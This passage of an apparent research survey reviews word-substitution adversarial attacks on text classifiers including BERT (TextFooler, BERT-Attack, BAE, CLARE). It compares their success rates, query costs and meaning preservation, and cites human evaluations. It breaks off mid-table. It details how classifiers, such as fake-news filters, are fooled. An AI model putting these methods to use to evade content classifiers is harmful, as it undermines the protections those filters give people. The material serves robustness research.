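Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. Besides MR, IMDB, Yelp and AG News, they used a set of news articles from a competition on detecting fake news, which averaged 885 words, and the entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI. For the five classification tasks they trained three kinds of target model:

- WordCNN, a convolutional network that looks at groups of three, four and five neighbouring words.
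- WordLSTM, a single-layer LSTM that reads the text in both directions.
- BERT in its smaller version, with 110 million parameters.

On the entailment tasks they attacked BERT and two older networks for comparing sentences, InferSent and ESIM.

These are the results for BERT. "Similarity" is the USE score between the original and altered texts.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Similarity | Queries | Average length in words |
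|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 | 20 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 | 215 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 | 152 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 | 43 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 | 885 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.45 | 60 | 8 |

The paper's text gives the Yelp result as a fall from 95.6% to 6.8%. Those figures come from the *TextFool* draft, so Jin and colleagues seem to have updated the table but missed the sentence.

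The attack's success rate works out to 80% on fake news, between 85% and 87% on IMDB, MR and AG News, 93% on Yelp and 96% on SNLI. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6% on text from the same kinds of sources as its training data, and from 82.1% to 8.3% on text from other sources.

TextFooler changed only a small percentage of the words in long texts, but this still came to about 13 words in an average IMDB review and about 100 in an average news article, compared with three in an MR review and one or two in an SNLI hypothesis. It changed the largest share of words in AG News, more than one in five.

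On all five classification datasets, BERT kept more of its accuracy under attack than the older WordCNN and WordLSTM, though always less than 20%. On IMDB, TextFooler cut WordCNN's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing 3.5% of the words, and WordLSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1%. Jin and colleagues observe that models with higher original accuracy were generally harder to attack.

Fake news was the hardest dataset for the attack against all three models. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. The table's averages over both labels therefore overstate how often someone could get fake articles past such a filter.

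When Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line between the share of words changed and the USE similarity score, it explained 94% of the variation in similarity on the classification tasks and 97% on the entailment tasks. They take this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But it also means that the average USE score adds little once the share of changed words is known, and reveals little about the quality of the replacements.

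### Why queries grow with length

The number of queries rises roughly in line with the length of the text. For a text of n words, the attack makes one query for the original and n for the ranking, and then at most 50 for each word that it tries to replace. If it tries m words, the total is at most

1 + n + 50m

Since m can't be larger than n, the total never exceeds 1 + 51n queries. For the 12-word review with its eight replaceable words, the limit is 1 + 12 + 400 = 413.

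Against BERT, the attack used between five and just over eight queries per word. Long texts needed fewer queries per word because ranking always takes one query per word, while testing replacements, which takes more queries, covers a smaller share of a long text. The fake-news articles were 44 times as long as the MR reviews but took only 27 times as many queries. A single article still took 4,403 queries, which an online service could notice or charge for.

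### The comparison with earlier attacks

Jin and colleagues compared their results with the published figures for three earlier attacks: TextBugger, the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues, and a 2018 greedy word-replacement attack by Kuleshov and colleagues.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextBugger | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| IMDB | Genetic search | 97.0% | 14.7% |
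| IMDB | TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| SNLI | Genetic search | 70.0% | 23.0% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 95.8% | 18.0% |
| Yelp | Kuleshov and colleagues | 74.8% | not given |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 97.8% | 10.6% |

TextFooler outperforms the earlier attacks throughout, but the comparison is weak. The earlier groups had not released their trained models, so Jin and colleagues trained their own and called the comparison "indirect" in the first version of the paper. They list the target as an LSTM for IMDB and Yelp and as InferSent for SNLI. But Alzantot and colleagues attacked a simpler feed-forward network on SNLI, so the two SNLI rows are for different types of model.

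In the IMDB rows, the problem is review length. Alzantot and colleagues used reviews of at most 100 words, while those in the TextFooler test averaged 215. The genetic search changed 14.7% of the words, or at most about 15 per review, and TextFooler changed 5.1%, or about 11. The gap in word counts is therefore much smaller than the gap in percentages.

Morris and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the two attacks differ in their constraints as well as their search methods. The genetic search required a word similarity of at least 0.75, while TextFooler required only 0.5. The results therefore can't show whether TextFooler searches better or simply allows worse synonyms. None of the rows involves BERT, so the comparison also doesn't show how the earlier attacks would have fared against a transformer.

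### Removing the ranking and the sentence filter

Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by replacing words in random order. They kept the share of words changed and the method of choosing replacements the same.

| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| After replacing words in random order | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
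| After replacing words in order of importance | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

On MR, the random attack lowered BERT's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the ranked attack lowered it by 75. Well-chosen synonyms do limited damage when the words they replace are picked at random, much as Gao and colleagues had found for random misspellings. Random replacement lowered accuracy most on SNLI, presumably because an eight-word hypothesis has few unimportant words.

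Holding the share of changed words fixed was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the order in which words are replaced. The comparison shows that following the ranking lowers the classifier's accuracy more for the same share of changed words. It doesn't show that a random attack has to fail. A random attack that could keep replacing words until the label flipped would presumably succeed more often, but it would alter the text more heavily.

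In a separate test, Jin and colleagues switched off the USE filter and kept everything else.

| Dataset | Accuracy after, with / without filter | Words changed, with / without | Queries, with / without | Similarity, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 11.5% / 6.2% | 16.7% / 14.8% | 166 / 131 | 0.65 / 0.58 |
| IMDB | 13.6% / 11.2% | 6.1% / 4.0% | 1,134 / 884 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| SNLI | 4.0% / 3.6% | 18.5% / 18.3% | 60 / 57 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
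| MNLI | 9.6% / 7.9% | 15.2% / 14.5% | 78 / 70 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

Without the filter, the attack had more candidates to test for each word but needed fewer queries, because it found a damaging replacement sooner. Its output was also less similar to the original texts. In the paper's examples, the filtered attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", and the unfiltered one changed it to "melrose mise". In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", the filtered attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", and the unfiltered one replaced it with "diction". The filtered replacements are better but still poor. *Melrose Place* is a television series, for example, and "melrose spot" no longer refers to it.

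The filter made almost no difference on SNLI. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which they say is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under 20 tokens. The TextAttack recipe suggests a simpler explanation, because it skips the filter for texts of fewer than 15 words. If the original code did the same, most SNLI hypotheses never went through the filter, and switching it off could hardly change anything. The average similarity of 0.45 on SNLI also supports this explanation, since it is below the cut-off whether read as a true cosine or as the code's mistaken score. Some MR reviews are also shorter than 15 words, so the MR figures may understate the filter's effect when it runs.

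### Errors in the altered texts

Jin and colleagues describe three kinds of error in TextFooler's output, one of which comes from words with several senses. For example, the attack changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but here "shows" means presenting an object. The counter-fitted embeddings have only one vector for "show", so they can't separate the two senses.

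Other errors are grammatical. "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle". Jin and colleagues point out that "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb, and that it is close in meaning to "motorcycle". In the draft, they also describe a boy who is "sitting still" and, after the attack, "sitting anymore". "Still" and "anymore" are related when they refer to time, but here "still" means "without moving". Both words are adverbs, so a part-of-speech filter wouldn't catch the error. They leave better grammar filters to future work.

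The remaining kind changes the correct answer. For example, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails the hypothesis "a kid is running". If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer establishes whether the hypothesis is true, so the correct label becomes "neutral". A classifier that switches from entailment to neutral is then right, but the attack counts it as fooled. The same swap in a film review would not change the correct label, because the child's sex has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. BERT was therefore probably right about some of the altered SNLI texts that the attack counted as successes, and its true accuracy after the attack was probably above 4.0%.

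Jin and colleagues regard this as mainly a problem for entailment, but it also occurs in sentiment classification. One attack printed by Morris and colleagues changed a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" into one "pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". BERT's prediction went from 99.1% positive to 59.2% negative. Because "pompous" is a critical word, a reader who saw only the altered sentence might well agree with BERT.

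In one of the paper's examples of good results, the original review and the attacked version are probably swapped. The review labeled as the original "cuts to the knot" of what it means to "face your scares", while the one labeled as attacked "cuts to the core" of what it means to "face your fears" and is much better English. Jin and colleagues cite a phrase from the version labeled as attacked, "the big metaphorical wave", as evidence that TextFooler produces smooth text. If the labels are swapped, the human reviewer wrote that phrase and TextFooler changed it to "the overwhelming metaphorical wave".

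## Replacements proposed by masked language models, 2020 to 2021

TextFooler's word vectors give a word the same neighbours in every sentence, so a substitute can be a synonym of the original word and still not fit the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, use the example "The restaurant service was poor". "Broke" is a synonym of "poor" when it means having no money, but it makes no sense here, while "terrible" would fit. TextFooler's sentence encoder may reject "broke", but it can't propose "terrible" if that word isn't among the neighbours of "poor".

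In 2020 several groups instead took candidate replacements from a masked language model, because such a model learns which words fit a context. The attacker runs this model separately from the target model, even when both are versions of BERT.

### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a pre-trained BERT to attack classifiers fine-tuned from BERT. It first replaces each word in turn with BERT's mask token and ranks the words by how far the correct label's logit falls.

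The attack then runs its own BERT once over the whole text. At every position, BERT gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the attack keeps the K most probable. The paper does not specify K, but comments in the TextAttack recipe give it as 48 for all datasets, based on correspondence with one of the paper's authors.

The attack leaves every word unmasked during this run. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. With "cat" visible, BERT's predictions stay closer to the original word. This also saves time, because masking would take a separate run of BERT for each word. But BERT predicts all the candidates from the original text, so they may clash with replacements that the attack has already made elsewhere in the sentence.

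The attack removes stop words from the candidate lists and, for sentiment tasks, also removes antonyms, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms. It then goes down the ranking as TextFooler does, but accepts the first candidate that flips the label instead of looking for the one most similar to the original. This saves queries but skips a final check on meaning.

### Words that BERT splits into pieces

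BERT predicts tokens, and a rare word consists of several. Suppose it splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able". BERT then offers K candidates for each piece, and any combination of them might form a word. A word of t pieces has Kᵗ combinations:

| Pieces (t) | Combinations with K = 48 | Combinations with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 |
| 2 | 2,304 | 64 |
| 3 | 110,592 | 512 |
| 4 | 5,308,416 | 4,096 |

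Li, Ma and colleagues describe running every combination through BERT, ranking them by perplexity and keeping the best K. This uses no queries to the target model, but at a thousand combinations a second, a three-piece word would take almost two minutes. TextAttack's developers warned users that the attack was "super slow", and as of August 2026 TextAttack sets K to 8 by default.

OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, uses only the top four candidates for each piece and scores only the first 24 combinations. Three pieces have 4³ = 64 combinations, which the code lists with the first piece changing slowest, so the first 24 include only the top two candidates for the first piece. The code also gives BERT the pieces without the rest of the sentence, so the ranking for these words ignores the context that the method is supposed to use.

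Li, Ma and colleagues report an average of 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 for the genetic search. Scoring every combination would almost certainly have taken longer, so their code probably cut the list short too. Skipping the split words weakened the attack only slightly, raising BERT's accuracy after the attack from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI.

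### How BERT-Attack compared with TextFooler

Li, Ma and colleagues used the same 1,000 test texts per dataset as Jin and colleagues. BERT's accuracy before the attack was 95.6% on Yelp, 90.9% on IMDB and 94.2% on AG News.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 0.74 |
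| Yelp | Genetic search | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 | not given |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| IMDB | Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | not given |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 0.63 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 0.57 |
| AG News | Genetic search | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 | not given |

BERT-Attack lowered accuracy by only about two points more than TextFooler did, but it used only 37% to 60% as many queries and changed between a third and just under three-quarters as many words. In a test on just 50 IMDB reviews, the genetic search fooled BERT on only about half.

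BERT-Attack doesn't check sentence similarity while it searches. According to the comments in the TextAttack recipe, Li, Ma and colleagues generated all the altered texts first and then discarded those with low USE scores. They set the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. Discarding the least similar texts raises the averages in the similarity column and lowers the success rates, so both depend partly on cut-offs that varied by dataset. TextAttack uses a fixed cosine cut-off of 0.2, which allows the two sentence vectors to be up to 78 degrees apart.

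On SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy further than BERT-Attack did, to 4.0% compared with 7.4%, but it needed 60 queries to BERT-Attack's 16. Li, Ma and colleagues suspect that such short texts give the language model too little context. BERT-Attack also left an LSTM on IMDB with 10.2% accuracy, while TextFooler had reduced the same type of network to 0.3%. The language model's advantage over word vectors is therefore clearest against BERT on longer texts.

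### BAE

Garg and Ramakrishnan published their attack at about the same time. BAE also allows new words, so the altered text can be longer than the original. It ranks words by deleting each in turn, as TextFooler does, and has four variants:

- BAE-R replaces the word.
- BAE-I inserts a new word to its left or right.
- BAE-R/I does one or the other.
- BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside it.

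To replace a word, BAE masks it and takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions. To insert a new word, it adds a mask next to an existing one. BERT predicts from the text as altered so far, so each prediction takes earlier changes into account, but BERT has to run again at every step. Because the mask hides the original word, BAE depends more than BERT-Attack on the filters that follow. It removes stop words, antonyms in sentiment tasks, and any replacement with a different part of speech. The USE similarity between the original and altered texts must be at least 0.8. BAE then chooses among the remaining candidates in the same way as TextFooler.

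These are the results against BERT on the four datasets with at least 500 test texts. MPQA contains short opinion phrases, Subj contains subjective and objective sentences, and TREC contains questions to classify by type.

| BERT's accuracy | MR | MPQA | Subj | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 85.3% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| After TextFooler | 30.7% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 42.8% |
| After BAE-R | 44.1% | 43.9% | 77.2% | 37.2% |
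| After BAE-I | 32.1% | 33.5% | 74.6% | 32.2% |
| After BAE-R/I | 20.3% | 24.5% | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| After BAE-R+I | 19.2% | 24.3% | 58.5% | 20.2% |

BAE-R, the closest equivalent to TextFooler, did less damage than TextFooler on every dataset here except TREC, and also on the three remaining datasets, which are sets of sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's own predictions may not shift the internal representations of a classifier built from BERT very far. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-Attack uses the same language model and beat TextFooler on most datasets. BERT-Attack also had no part-of-speech or sentence filter to slow down its search.

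Much of the stronger variants' success comes from insertion. On MR, 24.3% of the test texts fooled BERT when BAE could either replace or insert words, but not when it could only replace them. Another comparison found that 12.9% fooled BERT when BAE had both options, but not when it could only insert. Insertion also keeps every original word, so USE scores stay high. On MR, BAE-I averaged 0.96, compared with 0.87 for BAE-R. In one example, BERT labelled "This film offers many delights and surprises" as positive but "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" as negative, even though the added words included "lovely" and "pleasant".

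The Amazon, Yelp and IMDB sets differ from those that other papers attack. Each has only 100 test sentences, so one sentence changes the accuracy by a percentage point. The sentences average 10 to 18 words, which is too short for BAE's main filter. According to the TextAttack recipe, BAE measured USE similarity over a window of 15 words and used a threshold of only 0.1 for shorter inputs. In support of this, BAE-R's average similarity against BERT on Amazon was 0.77, below the official minimum of 0.8.

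Researchers still use BAE as a baseline. *destroR* (2025), which tests classifiers for Bangla, names it and TextFooler as the standard baselines for black-box word substitution. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* compares its genetic search with BAE. In the best case, the genetic search reduces a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduces it to 27.6%. But the genetic search changed almost twice as many words and had no limit on similarity or part of speech, so it searched a larger space.

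### CLARE

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, added a way to shorten the text. Their attack, CLARE, can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. The paper illustrates the three actions on a news item about "the government's cybersecurity chief":

| Action | What the language model sees | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
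| Replace | the government's (mask) chief | the government's security chief |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity (mask) chief | the government's cybersecurity defense chief |
| Merge | the government's (mask) | the government's consultant |

A merge can also keep one of the two words, in effect deleting the other. CLARE merges only within noun phrases, which Li, Zhang and colleagues found produced better grammar. TextFooler can't change "cybersecurity" because its word vectors don't include it.

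The masked language model is a small version of RoBERTa. A word z becomes a candidate if it passes two thresholds, k and ℓ:

p_MLM(z | masked text) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ

Here p_MLM is the language model's probability for z, and x_z is the text with z filled in. The first threshold is for fluency and the second, based on USE, is for meaning. CLARE submits the text with each candidate to the target model and keeps the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability.

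CLARE then uses the same score to choose between the actions at each position. Suppose the target model gives the news item's correct topic a probability of 0.90. The best replacement at "cybersecurity" lowers this to 0.62, the best insertion to 0.71 and the best merge to 0.48. CLARE keeps only the merge, so that it never makes two changes at the same position. After doing this at every position, it sorts the chosen actions by score and applies them in that order until the label flips or it reaches a set number of changes.

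CLARE needs no separate importance ranking because it first tests every candidate change on the original text. Like PWWS, it takes into account how much an actual change at each position lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. With ten candidates each for replacement and insertion at every position, a 46-word AG News item would take 920 queries before the first change, not counting merges. The paper's comparison with other attacks does not include query counts.

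Li, Zhang and colleagues tested texts of up to 100 words on a BERT classifier.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | New grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| Yelp | TextFooler with fluency filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 91 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
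| Yelp | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 84 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| AG News | TextFooler with fluency filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 145 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| AG News | CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The rows with the fluency filter are the strongest evidence for using a language model to propose the words. In this version, GPT-2, another language model, keeps only the most fluent fifth of TextFooler's candidates. The filter made the altered texts more fluent but cut the success rate by more than half, because few of the neighbours in the table suited the sentence. BERT-Attack and CLARE reached similar or better fluency with at least twice the success rate.

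BERT-Attack does much worse in the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues than in its own paper, where the AG News figures work out to a success rate of 88.7%. TextFooler's rate also falls between the two papers, from 86.7% to 56.1%. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave every attack the same similarity filter, which BERT-Attack originally lacked, and kept the punctuation in the texts because they had found that a classifier is easier to fool without it. The success rates in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

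When limited to one type of action, CLARE succeeded on 68.1% of AG News texts by inserting, 66.7% by replacing and 47.2% by merging. The replace-only version beat BERT-Attack's 63.4%, and Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CLARE's better order of changes. Using BERT instead of RoBERTa as the language model barely affected the success rate but raised the share of changed words from 6.1% to 8.3%. Like Garg and Ramakrishnan, they suspect that BERT's predictions are less effective against a BERT classifier.

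### Fluent words with the wrong meaning

A masked language model learns which words are plausible in context, and a plausible word can mean the opposite of the original. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may well propose "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". The search makes this problem worse because it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most, and a word that reverses the opinion will lower that score a great deal if the classifier works properly. One such candidate among fifty is enough to reverse the sentence's meaning if it gets past the filters.

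Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted how many candidates were real synonyms. They took the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News texts, generated 30 candidates for each by three methods, and looked up the candidates in WordNet.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word masked | BERT, word visible |
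|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Leaving the word visible nearly doubled the number of right-sense synonyms, as Li, Ma and colleagues would expect, but there was still only about one for every seven words. WordNet is a strict judge, since a substitute can preserve a sentence's meaning well enough without being a listed synonym. Even so, BERT did worse than the word vectors it was meant to improve on. (Chiang and Lee say that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE leaves it visible, which is the reverse of what the two papers describe.)

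Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, tried to base BERT's predictions on both the context and the original word. They gave BERT the original text paired with a copy in which the word was masked, took the top 50 predictions for the mask, and filtered them using counter-fitted vectors and USE. Against BERT on IMDB, their attack reduced accuracy to 9.5% and changed 4.2% of the words, while TextFooler reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed 6.1%. On MR and SNLI the two attacks were within a percentage point of each other on both measures, but the new attack caused far fewer grammatical errors. Where TextFooler turned "a portrait of grace in this world" into "a spitting of grace in this universe", it produced "a sketch of beauty in this world". Maheshwary and colleagues concede that some candidates still aren't synonyms, and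 that running BERT for every word slows the attack down.

The four methods guard the meaning in different ways:

| Attack | Does the language model see the original word? | Checks on meaning during the search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Yes | Antonym filter, for sentiment tasks only |
| BAE | No | USE, part of speech for replacements, antonym filter for sentiment tasks |
| CLARE | No | USE |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | Yes, in the intact copy | Counter-fitted vectors and USE |

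An antonym filter that covers only sentiment tasks does not block antonyms in entailment tasks, where they can turn an entailment into a contradiction. TextAttack's recipe for BERT-Attack lists no antonym filter among its constraints, and OpenAttack's filter is off by default, so even on film reviews, someone who runs either version may count "good" changed to "bad" as a success.

USE is a weak safeguard on its own because it lets unsuitable words through. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed CLARE's fluency threshold and drew 200 random words for each position, so that only the similarity filter screened them. The success rate on AG News rose from 79.1% to 95.7%, while average similarity fell from 0.76 to 0.61 and perplexity nearly doubled.

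With both thresholds in place, CLARE's output reads well but often changes the facts in the original text. In one news item "live television" became "cable television", and in another the location of a baseball report changed from Los Angeles to Milwaukee. Nouns accounted for 64% of CLARE's replacements on AG News, so changes of fact are to be expected. These changes usually don't affect the topic of a news item, but in other tasks they can change the correct label. When CLARE added "Mall" to the name of a clothing shop in an encyclopedia entry, the classifier switched from "company" to "building", and a human reader might do the same. Human ratings of such texts vary from paper to paper, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites several studies in which word-level attacks failed to preserve meaning despite their similarity constraints.

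## Re-testing the attacks: search methods, constraints and human readers, 2020 to 2023

Most new attacks used their own search method, source of candidate words and filters, so a single success rate measured the combined effect of all three. Between 2020 and 2023, some groups kept the filters fixed and changed only the search method. Others showed the altered texts to readers to check whether they kept their original label and meaning.

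### Five searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to compare five search algorithms under identical constraints. Two of them were the genetic search and particle swarm optimisation. The other three work like this:

- *Greedy search* tries every substitute at every position, makes the one swap that lowers the correct label's probability most, and then tests every position again.
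- *Beam search* does the same but carries the best four or eight texts into the next round instead of one.
- *Ranked greedy search*, as in TextFooler and PWWS, visits each word once, in order of importance.

For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the number of queries grows as W × T for the ranked search and as W² × T for the greedy search. Beam search multiplies the greedy figure by the number of texts it keeps. Doubling the length of a review therefore doubles the number of queries for ranked search and quadruples it for greedy and beam search.

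Each search method ran in three search spaces. One constraint is BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching the vectors BERT gives their tokens.

| Source of substitutes | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | Word similarity, BERTScore, same part of speech |
| HowNet | BERTScore, same part of speech |
| WordNet | USE similarity, same part of speech |

All the similarity thresholds were 0.9. These are the results for BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

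| Search | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranked greedy, by deleting words | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Ranked greedy, PWWS formula | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, eight texts kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
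| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The choice of search space affects an attack's success rate far more than the choice of search method. A search that ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, succeeds against the same classifier on 33.7% of reviews in one space and 91.9% in another. Within any one space, the success rates of the best and worst search methods in the table differ by at most 24 percentage points.

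In the word-vector space, the particle swarm's success rate was higher than the deletion ranking's by 14 points on Yelp, 5 on MR and 2 on SNLI, but the swarm used 57 to 107 times as many queries. Its real query count is probably even higher, because these averages leave out failed attacks, in which the swarm can run through all its rounds. Beam search offers a better trade-off, because its success rate across all the tests was only 1.2% lower than the swarm's on average, while the swarm needed about six times as many queries.

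Two of the older methods did poorly. The genetic search used more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 tests and had a higher success rate in only one. The PWWS formula improved on simpler rankings, but in 8 of the 15 tests it used more queries than a plain greedy search, which succeeded more often on average. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and a ranked search for longer ones, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

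The slower searches can also change fewer words. On the Yelp reviews that every method flipped in the word-vector space, beam search changed 3.2% of the words and the deletion ranking changed 6.9%. The swarm changed 6.6%, so a higher success rate does not always mean fewer changed words.

### How much the order of words matters

The random-order results seem to conflict with TextFooler's test, in which replacing words at random left BERT with 68.3% accuracy on MR instead of 11.5%. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller loss. On Yelp, random order did 4 points worse than the ranking in the word-vector space and less than half a point worse in the WordNet space. On MR in the word-vector space, it did very slightly better.

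The two tests stopped the search at different points. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that the attack could change. With three changes in a 20-word review, a random choice has a 15% chance of including any particular word and less than a 2% chance of including both of two particular words. The random search in the benchmark had no such limit and could keep replacing words until the label flipped or it had tried them all, so it eventually reached the important words. It changed more words as a result. On Yelp in the HowNet space, it altered 7.5% of the words, compared with 5.1% for the deletion ranking.

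Even without a fixed limit, random order lost 20 points on Yelp in the HowNet space. A likely reason is that the BERTScore threshold limits the total change to the text. HowNet offers many substitutes, so a random search can use up the allowed change on words that hardly matter and have too little left for the ones that do. In the word-vector space, most words have few substitutes above the 0.9 threshold, and the search may run out of candidates before it uses up the allowed change.

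Ranking words thus mainly reduces the number of words changed, and only sometimes raises the success rate. It can also take more queries. On Yelp in the word-vector space, the random search used 61 queries and the deletion ranking used 189, most of which must have been used for the ranking itself.

### The genetic search and TextFooler under the same rules

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search. Morris and colleagues repeated the comparison on MR with BERT as the target, giving both searches the same constraints.

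| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with one to four points for changing the search. TextFooler's search is still more practical, because the genetic search used 42 times as many queries to gain four points.

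That makes it important to know whether the texts that loose constraints admit still mean the same.

### Similar, or the same in meaning?

Jin and colleagues had asked readers to judge TextFooler's output. On MR, readers gave the altered text the same label as the original 92% of the time and rated its similarity to the original at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Morris and colleagues suspected that "similar" was the wrong word to use because two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even when they mean different things. For example, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" and left most of the surrounding sentence unchanged. They instead asked crowd workers to rate the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and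 highlighted the characters that differed. They drew 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings of each.

TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic search's averaged 2.70. The other study's similarity of 0.91 would be about 4.6 on the same five-point scale, so the gap between the two studies is wide, although they used different readers, texts and questions. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most popular answer, so the averages are more reliable than the rating of any single text.

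In a separate test on MR, workers saw a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences and guessed which had been altered by a computer. They marked 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered, and 19% of the real ones. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's outputs and about a third of the genetic search's. Many were errors that people seldom make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" and "i can't compares".

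### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then asked how well TextFooler would perform if its constraints matched what readers accept. Their version, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search method but changes the constraints.

"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" used human ratings to set the thresholds for TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. Workers first judged whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the word threshold was set at a cosine similarity of 0.9. Workers then rated 100 texts generated at each of five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, the average worker agreed that the meaning was intact, so TFAdjusted uses that threshold. Its word vectors can be at most 26 degrees apart, compared with 60 in TextFooler, and its sentence vectors 11 degrees, compared with 29. The sentence figures aren't strictly comparable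 because TFAdjusted uses a version of BERT as its encoder instead of USE. TFAdjusted also rejects any change that adds an error according to LanguageTool.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
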